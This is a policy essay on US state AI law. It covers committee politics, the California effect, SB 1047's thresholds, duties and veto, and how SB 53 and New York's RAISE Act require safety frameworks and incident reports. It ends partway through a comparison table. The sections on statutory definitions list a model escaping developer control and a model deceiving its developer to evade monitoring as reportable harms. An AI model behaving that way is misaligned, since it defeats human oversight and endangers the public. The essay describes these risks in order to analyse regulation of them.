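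*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) describes how a bill can get stuck in committee in North Carolina, which has a Democratic governor and a Republican legislature. Two House committees approved House Bill 934, an AI bill with enforcement provisions, a week apart in spring 2025. It then went to a third committee, on election law, and stayed there without being voted down.

One-party control is too common to be the whole explanation. After the 2024 elections, one party held both chambers and the governorship in about three-quarters of the states. According to Brennen, by July 2026, 61% of the states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had enacted some kind of AI law that year.

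Frontier laws have a clearer partisan pattern. Five states had frontier bills in 2025. Democrats had full control of four of them (California, New York, Illinois and Rhode Island), and the parties shared power in Michigan. California and New York enacted their bills that year, and the Illinois legislature passed one in 2026. Five states are too few for a statistical test, but Democratic control appears to have helped bills become law without guaranteeing it. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 shows that a governor can stop a bill from his own party.

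These states are also unusual because they introduce many AI bills and pass few. CCIA listed 131 bills and 5 laws for New York, compared with 80 bills and 12 laws for Texas. Its figures for California, 56 bills and 3 laws, predate the governor's autumn signings. Gluck and colleagues found that Democrats introduced more than 75% of AI bills in 2025, but Republicans introduced nearly 41% of those that became law.

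In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 bills using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. Richer, more Democratic states with younger populations introduced the most bills. In their follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), they found more failed bills in richer states and speculated that powerful technology companies in rich Democratic states may persuade legislators to stall. Many of the bills were still pending when they collected their data.

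Having developers nearby may both help and hinder a state's efforts to regulate them. Wiener represents San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, so he could easily find people who understood the technology and worried about it, but the companies could also easily reach his colleagues. New York passed its law even though no leading frontier developer is based there, which suggests that location helps explain why California went first but is not a requirement.

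Short legislative sessions explain little about why states passed frontier AI laws. A legislature that meets briefly has to vote on bills quickly or lose them, but California and New York, which passed frontier laws, have full-time legislatures that sit for much of the year. The Texas legislature meets in regular session for 140 days every two years. It passed more AI laws than either state by CCIA's count, but no frontier law. Parinandi and colleagues found no significant link between adopting AI laws and legislative professionalism, a measure that combines pay, staff and session length. Deadlines did matter in California, where both chambers held their final votes on SB 53 in the last two days of the 2025 session.

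Committed authors probably mattered more. Wiener introduced a second bill after Newsom vetoed his first, and Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, had trained in computer science and worked at the data company Palantir. Their role is easy to exaggerate, because authors become well known when their bills pass. Fiefia was also committed, but he withdrew his Utah bill in 2026, though he plans to bring it back.

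State legislators also had outside help, without which a legislator with a small staff would struggle to write rules for frontier developers. The sponsors of SB 53 included Encode, a youth-led group that works on AI policy, and the Secure AI Project, which specialises in legislation on risks from advanced AI.

If groups like these were handing out ready-made bills, similar wording should appear in different states. A 2026 study by the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, and CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, compared 1,804 state and federal bills and found that they often contain language borrowed and refined from one another. Kim also found shared wording between states, but attributed much of it to routine practices, such as reintroducing last year's bill, so it is unlikely that a few groups wrote most AI bills. It is more plausible that a few groups wrote most frontier bills,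 since there are only a handful of them and few people know how to write one.

### Venue shopping and the California effect

In 1991 the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described venue shopping, in which groups that keep losing in one institution take their cause to another with authority over the same question. Their theory predicts that supporters of frontier AI regulation would turn to the states after failing in Washington, and that opponents who lost in the states would turn to Washington.

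The first prediction is only half right. Wiener may have expected Congress to fail, but he acted before it did. He published an outline of a frontier AI bill in September 2023, the month Schumer's forums began, and introduced SB 1047 three months before the senators' roadmap appeared.

CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad Connecticut AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, according to Broadband Breakfast. The governor signed it, and CCIA's president continued to argue in Washington for a single national standard. But CCIA had already argued for federal preemption in November 2025, so it was working at the state and federal levels at the same time.

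In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff describe a related tactic they call subsystem shopping, in which advocates choose the policy field as well as the institution. A legislator worried about biased algorithms can write an insurance bill and keep it out of the parties' fights over race and policing. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislative offices in 44 states in 2021 and 2022, with a response rate of about 2%, and studied laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They concluded that this flexibility helped early AI bills win support from both parties. Legislators have less of this flexibility with a frontier bill, because it regulates the developer directly and does not fit within an older field such as insurance.

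David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, used the term "California effect" for a different process in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. When a large, rich market sets strict rules, companies that want to sell there may find it cheaper to meet those rules everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Once they have paid to comply, they also have a reason to want their competitors held to the same standard elsewhere.

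Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, which wants a single federal standard, makes the first part of this argument when he complains that companies operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". The argument fits frontier developers well, since they offer the same models everywhere. If it is right, a California law will have national influence, and supporters and opponents will fight hardest over large states. It doesn't show that California will pass such a law. Advocates can gain more by winning there than in a small state, but they still need a willing legislature and governor.

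### Could anyone have seen this coming by 2021?

Vogel's main example was car emissions. California began regulating exhaust in the 1960s, before the federal government did. In 1967 Congress barred other states from setting their own standards for new cars but let California apply for permission to go further, and in 1977 it let other states copy California's rules. More than a dozen had done so by 2021. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) draws the same comparison for AI, noting that carmakers often complied with California's stricter standards. The case also showed that the federal government could restrict a state's power to regulate, since the first Trump administration withdrew part of California's permission in 2019.

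Data-breach notification is a closer match, because requiring a company to disclose a security failure is much like requiring an AI developer to report a dangerous incident. In 2002 California passed a law that required companies to tell people when someone stole their personal data. Every other state had a similar law by 2018, while Congress had still not passed a general one.

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 was even more directly connected to frontier AI, because it regulated some of the same companies. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had collected enough signatures to put a privacy law on the state ballot. He agreed to withdraw it if the legislature passed its own version, which it did in June 2018. When Dafoe published his research agenda that August, California had already shown that it would regulate Google and Facebook while Congress hesitated. Virginia and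 Colorado passed privacy laws in 2021.

States were also already passing AI laws. Nevada authorised self-driving cars in 2011, according to Parinandi and colleagues. A US Chamber of Commerce map reproduced in *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) showed AI legislation enacted or pending in every state in 2021.

By 2021, a careful observer could have predicted that states would regulate AI if Congress didn't, and that California would lead. It was harder to predict that they would regulate catastrophic risk. People who thought of advanced AI as a consumer technology had three good precedents for state action, but Dafoe and his colleagues thought of it more as a strategic technology like nuclear energy. Only the federal government can regulate radiation safety at US nuclear plants, so the comparison gave them a reason to focus on federal policy. But Congress had created that exclusive authority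 by statute, and it had passed no such statute for AI.

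## What would California's SB 1047 have required, and why was it vetoed?

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. California's legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The main reason he gave was that the bill singled out models by size, even though a small model could be just as dangerous. That was a real weakness, but it can't fully explain the veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out models by size.

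### Which models it covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a newly trained model as a "covered model" if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Developers were to estimate the cost themselves, using average cloud prices at the start of training.

Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, at a time when one dollar buys 10^18 operations. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives:

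6 × (500 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.08 × 10^26 operations

The computing costs about $108 million, so the bill covers the model. If the company stops at 33 trillion tokens, it uses 9.9 × 10^25 operations and pays $99 million, and the model falls just outside the bill's coverage.

If cloud prices were 10% lower, the bill would also not apply to the original model, because the same training run would cost about $97 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million. At the prices they assumed, the bill would not have applied until about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

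The bill set separate thresholds for fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Below that computing threshold, the original developer generally stayed responsible for the modified copy.

That made the original developer responsible for extensive changes by others. In their June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the data used to train GPT-4 with the amount needed to fine-tune a model. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI told customers that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Someone else could therefore alter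 a model with a tiny fraction of the original training data, and the developer would have to allow for changes using up to nearly a third of the original compute. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety after changes that large.

The final wording also left a gap. It made the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $10,000 belonged to neither category. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, since cheap fine-tuning is how a criminal would most likely remove a model's safeguards. The developer would still have had to consider such changes before release, because its safety plan had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications.

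The bill would have let a state agency change the compute thresholds from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation. The committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of the compute needed for the bill to cover them, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

### What a developer had to do

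The duties depended on the idea of a "critical harm". The bill listed three kinds, plus a catch-all for anything of comparable gravity:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it

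A developer would not have been responsible for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. An earlier version of the bill excluded any harm that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out that this version might not cover a stabbing spree by a robot, because the robot's maker could just as easily have stabbed people with a knife.

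Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model from theft and misuse, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. It would also have had to write a safety and security protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The protocol had to describe the tests the developer would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and let the attorney general read the full one.

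Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests so that others could repeat them. It would also have had to take reasonable care to build in safeguards, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. This ban was the part of the bill most likely to keep a product off the market, but the bill did not define "unreasonable". Developers would have had to judge for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable, and a court might later have disagreed.

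From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The company would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general if the theft of a model's weights, or a model acting without a user's request, demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

The bill would also have covered cloud companies operating clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. If a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the company would have had to identify the customer and be able to shut off the machines.

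The bill's whistleblower protections were broader than its other provisions. They would have covered employees who warned the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner about a model of any size, if they had reasonable cause to believe that it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protections would have applied even if the employer had broken no law. Developers would also have had to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who used it monthly updates.

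Only the attorney general could sue developers under the bill's main provisions. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $10.8 million and $32.4 million for the invented model above. These fines applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise, the attorney general could ask a court to order the developer to comply.

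### How the bill changed in seven months

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The March version would have required much more of developers before they trained a model. A company would have had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in the model. It would then have certified its finding, under penalty of perjury, to a new regulator called the Frontier Model Division.

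The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff replied in their April analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), that a developer only had to decide whether it could make the finding. If it couldn't, which they thought likely for most developers, it could still train the model with safeguards in place. That was a fair reading of the text, but a procedure that most companies would fail at the outset had little point, and in June the Assembly committee removed it and gave every covered developer the same duties. The committee also made audits compulsory, created a board to supervise the regulator, and let the regulator adjust the compute thresholds.

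Wiener announced the largest concessions on 15 August, as the bill left the Assembly's appropriations committee. He dropped the proposed regulator, gave its main tasks to an existing state agency and enlarged the board to nine members, who would approve the agency's rules. He also removed the perjury clause. AI companies had been warning loudly that startup founders could go to jail, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*.

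| | March 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, with separate thresholds for fine-tuning |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing agency, with a new board to approve its rules |
| Developer's certification | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement to the attorney general, with no perjury clause |
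| Audits | As appropriate | Every year from 2026, by an outsider |
| Fines | Possible before any harm | Only after harm, or under an imminent threat |
| Safety protocol | Filed with the regulator | Published with redactions |

The change to liability mattered most, and accounts of it differ. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* overstated the change when it reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, explained in his *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a court could still issue an injunction if a company's conduct threatened irreparable injury, though the bar for that is high. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the bill in much the same way in his *Guide to SB 1047*.

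A company that skipped its tests would therefore have faced a court order at worst if no harm followed. If harm did follow, the company could have owed damages as well as a fine, but no payment would make up for mass casualties. The amendment protected companies from an overzealous attorney general, but it also removed much of the state's power to punish carelessness before it caused harm. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* quoted industry experts who thought the August changes had weakened the bill.

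The amendments also made the bill stricter in one respect. Under the earlier version, companies would have sent their safety protocols and audit reports to the regulator. Because the amendments removed that regulator, Wiener required companies to publish the documents, so outsiders would have seen more.

### Who took which side

Three groups sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a San Francisco research organisation, and Encode Justice, now called Encode, were worried about catastrophe. Economic Security California Action cared more about the power of large companies. It pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both the cloud computing and many of the models that smaller firms needed. It wanted the bill's requirement that developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices, and its plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.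 Wiener dropped the pricing requirement in August, while CalCompute stayed in the bill but depended on funding from the legislature.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers in the world, supported the bill, as did a regional council of ironworkers and several small AI companies. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply with the bill, endorsed it in late August, though he said it was a tough call.

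In July, Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. It objected especially to the new regulator and to penalties before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of its suggestions but not all. The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill* reported that Anthropic wrote to Newsom in August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The company added that it wasn't certain, and it stopped short of a full endorsement.

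OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that a state law could slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that rules on national security should come from the federal government. Google also opposed it, as did Meta, which released the weights of its main models for anyone to download. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, campaigned against it. Trade groups including TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and CCIA also opposed it.

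LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows that all four legislators who authored the bill were Democrats. The bill's most prominent political opponents were also Democrats. In mid-August, eight California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in the House, called it well-intentioned but ill-informed.

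Republicans were less involved. *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024) shows that the committee's three Republicans did not vote on SB 1047, though they voted for two other technology bills the same day. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (FastDemocracy) lists at least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, among the Assembly members who voted yes. The main split was among Democrats. Most of the party's state legislators supported the bill, while the governor and much of the party's Silicon Valley wing in Congress opposed it.

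The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Early reports gave other totals because California legislators can add or change votes after the roll call. Fortune (2024) first reported the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, while *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reported 49 to 15. Overriding the veto would have required 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill received.

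### The case against the bill, and the replies

Meta and other supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had the most to lose. The Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would have to build a shutdown switch into a model and be held responsible for uses they could not control. The June amendments resolved the first objection by exempting copies on other people's computers from the shutdown requirement.

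But a developer can't take back weights it has published, and others can remove the safeguards cheaply. An open-weight model would therefore have had more trouble meeting the bill's standard for release than one that stays on its developer's servers. Supporters made a good argument that this extra burden reflected a real extra risk. A developer ought to hesitate before publishing a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, and the bill left developers free to publish models that couldn't. The remaining drawback was legal uncertainty, since a cautious company might have held back a harmless model until courts had decided some cases.

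Other critics wanted the state to regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. The Chamber argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm. Regulating use suits a bank that judges loan applications with AI, since the bank is easy to find and has a reputation to protect. It is much less likely to deter someone planning a mass poisoning, who is already willing to commit a far worse crime than breaking an AI law. The developer, however, can test the model once, before millions of people have it.

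With or without SB 1047, victims of a disaster could sue a developer for negligence. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff noted that California law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The bill would have specified in advance more of what careful conduct involved for developers.

Many opponents said that Washington should act instead. *Floor Alert* (2024), from the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition, asked legislators to support a national approach and pointed to the safety commitments companies had made to the White House. At the time, Biden's executive order was in force and federal scientists were writing guidance on testing. The bill would have given way to any federal law that preempted it, and state rules on audits would have had to be consistent with federal guidance. Wiener doubted that Congress and the White House would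 agree on a law, and his doubts look well founded, since President Trump revoked Biden's order within four months of the veto. The objection about cost was stronger, because a developer could have had to repeat the same work for several states with different tests and audits.

The remaining dispute was over the evidence for the dangers. The Chamber of Progress called them "speculative fiction". Supporters cited a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed. The statement showed that well-informed people were worried, but it didn't measure the danger. The Assembly committee's staff thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm.

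There was little evidence that the models of 2024 were dangerous, and supporters of the bill were mainly concerned about later ones. A year afterwards, in its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that early precautions might prove useless but that waiting for proof might leave society unprepared. SB 1047 would have partly addressed this problem by requiring developers to produce evidence through tests before the state restricted anything. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that some critics thought the bill neglected harms AI was already causing, such as deepfakes and discrimination. California had other bills on several of those subjects, and Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills in the month he vetoed SB 1047.

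### What the polls asked

Senator Scott Wiener's office claimed that polls had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support" for the bill. The best-known polls came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation. It polled Californians three times in July and August 2024 and found 59%, 65% and 70% support.

The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned its own poll and found 28% in favour and 46% against. The poll question described the bill as creating a state agency to decide how companies could develop AI, and mentioned that small startups might be fined tens of millions of dollars for disobeying bureaucrats and that companies might leave the state. The cost threshold alone makes the part about small startups misleading, since a firm that spends $100 million on one training run is not small.

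The institute's questions were also open to criticism. One described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if they failed to take appropriate precautions against catastrophe. Few people would object to precautions already described as appropriate. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so they were judging the description they were given. The polls are decent evidence that Californians liked the idea of safety tests for powerful AI, but not of what voters would have thought after a long argument about open-weight models or the attorney general's powers. There is little sign that any governor would have lost votes over the bill in 2024.

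### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected two of the opponents' main arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He objected to how the bill determined which models to regulate.

Newsom argued that a law confined to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or worse. This is possible, since a model trained mainly on biological data can be useful for designing pathogens at a fraction of the compute. Biden's order set a much lower threshold for such models for this reason, but SB 1047 did not.

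The bill's $100 million minimum training cost made the problem worse. The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027, but a model that cost $20 million to train would have stayed outside the law however badly it did in safety tests. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong general-purpose model and put the computing cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure leaves out staff and earlier experiments, but it suggests that cost would soon be a poor guide to a model's capabilities.

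This is an incomplete argument for a veto, though, because the obvious remedy for a bill that covers some dangerous models and misses others is to cover more of them. Newsom also contrasted a model's size with its "actual risks", as though the legislature had to choose between them, but SB 1047 used both. Size determined which developers had to run tests, and the risk that remained after testing and safeguards determined whether they could release the model. Heim and Koessler recommended using size and risk in much the same way.

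Newsom also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for important decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Regulating by use makes sense for a system that screens job applicants or runs part of a power station, but less sense for weapons of mass destruction, where the danger may begin with somebody typing questions into an ordinary chatbot. The bill's main duties also applied to the model as a whole, so a company using the model to summarise emails would not have needed a new safety protocol.

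Newsom's demand for more evidence was partly sincere. After the veto he convened a group of experts on frontier models, whose work fed into SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). But SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so he could evidently accept a law based on size. The main change was that SB 53 imposed lighter duties. It relies mostly on disclosure and does not prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

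That suggests the burden on developers mattered more than Newsom admitted in his veto message. Earlier in September, he had said at a technology conference that he was worried about a chilling effect on open-source AI, which he did not mention in the message. He opened the message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, used the same figure in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to argue that the veto was a setback for the whole world. Pressure from the AI companies and from senior Democrats probably influenced him, though nothing he published proves it.

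## What do SB 53, the RAISE Act and later state laws require?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report the most serious incidents to the state. Neither law prohibits a company from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, although SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a third, similar law that also requires a yearly outside audit. The three laws share most of their wording, so the complaint that state rules form a patchwork applies less to frontier safety than to AI law in general.

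### The working group's report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three experts what to do instead: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who runs Berkeley's college of computing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out their working group's conclusions the following June. Miles Brundage, who eight years earlier had described jobs in state government as mainly a way to gain experience, advised on this state policy for catastrophic risk by reviewing the draft. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI also reviewed it.

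The group began with a problem that had also affected SB 1047. Legislators had little evidence about the dangers of frontier models, and the companies they might regulate held much of it. Bommasani and colleagues cited a 2024 index that scored 14 large developers on how much they disclosed. Developers averaged 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce risks, and 15% for disclosing how their models affected people after release.

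Bommasani and colleagues thought the state could get more evidence by requiring companies to publish their safety practices and test results, which outsiders would check. Employees could report dangers without losing their jobs, and a government office would collect incident reports. The group's main historical examples included the tobacco and oil industries, whose companies had known more about the harm from their products than they told the public, but the group said it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives. Seth Baum had used the same two industries in 2018 to predict how AI companies might behave.

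The evidence had also changed since the veto. The report noted that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in case it could help someone make a weapon.

The report helped to move California from liability to transparency, but the group didn't reject liability. The group took no position on any bill, and it warned that disclosure alone would not put right harm caused by AI. Wiener and Newsom chose to build the next law, SB 53, mainly on disclosure. They also left out a legal safe harbour for outside researchers who test models. The group saw value in one because companies' terms of service often allow them to ban such researchers.

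### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. Wiener added disclosure rules after the working group reported, and those rules took their final form in Assembly amendments of 5 September, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The legislature credited the group in the bill's findings and repeated some of the group's principles almost word for word.

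The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, divides companies into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers.

The revenue test replaced SB 1047's minimum training cost of $100 million, so a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train one of the world's most capable models and avoid most of the law. The test spares companies too small to run a compliance department, but revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a company's model is.

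The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
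- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

If sixty people followed a chatbot's bad medical advice and died at different times over a year, their deaths would not count as a catastrophe under this definition, because they would not have come from a single incident.

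A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". It must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The company decides how to address each subject. For example, it must explain its approach to outside testing, but the law doesn't require a minimum amount of it.

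The company also has to comply with its framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. This is probably the most important part of the law, since it makes a voluntary promise legally enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can change a framework it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state cannot reject the change, though journalists, customers and legislators can see it.

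A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must give only basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all this in the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model, usually called a system card or model card.

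A company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. Large frontier developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. They may be the only routine information the state receives about an unreleased model.

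Frontier developers of either size must report a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

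The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Three of SB 53's four definitions of a reportable incident require that someone has already been harmed. The fourth, which covers deception, would tell officials about a danger before anyone got hurt. If criminals stole a frontier model's weights but had not yet used them, the theft alone would not be reportable, though it might be the best warning the state could get. SB 1047 would have covered a theft that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

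SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrower than those in SB 1047. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and leave out contractors. A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. If the employee sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct.

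SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines, but only after harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the state can fine a company for ignoring its own safety plan even if no harm results. The fine applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones also have duties under the law, but it provides no fine for neglecting them.

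### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 looked more like SB 1047. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered some cheaper models that developers had made through distillation, which means training a model to imitate a frontier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that the bill exempted accredited universities doing academic research.

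According to *Guide to the RAISE Act*, a covered developer had to write a safety protocol and review it every year, and could not knowingly make false statements in it. The developer also had to use appropriate safeguards, and could not release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the bill did not specify which safeguards were "appropriate" or which risks were "unreasonable". Developers had raised much the same objection to SB 1047.

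Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature's leaders to amend it. The changes went much further than the "certain clarifications" she described in her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, replaced the article the legislature had passed with a new one that took its definitions and disclosure duties mostly from SB 53. Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

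The new text dropped the ban on risky releases and the duty to install safeguards. It lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It also narrowed the range of incidents that developers must report. The June version had covered theft of weights, autonomous behaviour and failed safety controls whenever they gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk, even if no one had been hurt.

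Technology companies and their trade groups had lobbied Hochul to scale the bill back, and she proposed replacing much of it with California's language. The talks were private, so it is hard to connect any one deletion to a particular company. Developers already preparing for SB 53 had a reason to want the same rules in New York. Hochul could also present matching laws as an answer to the complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

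New York's legislature still got several provisions that California's law lacks. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects in their frameworks, while California's law requires them to describe only how they approach those subjects. New York's law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it, and large frontier developers pay for the office.

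A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with that office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The requirement works more like a register than a licence, because the developer does not need the office's approval for the model.

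Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that the office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements. It could therefore require more information without another vote in the legislature, which may be a bigger difference from California than the shorter deadline.

The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

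| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
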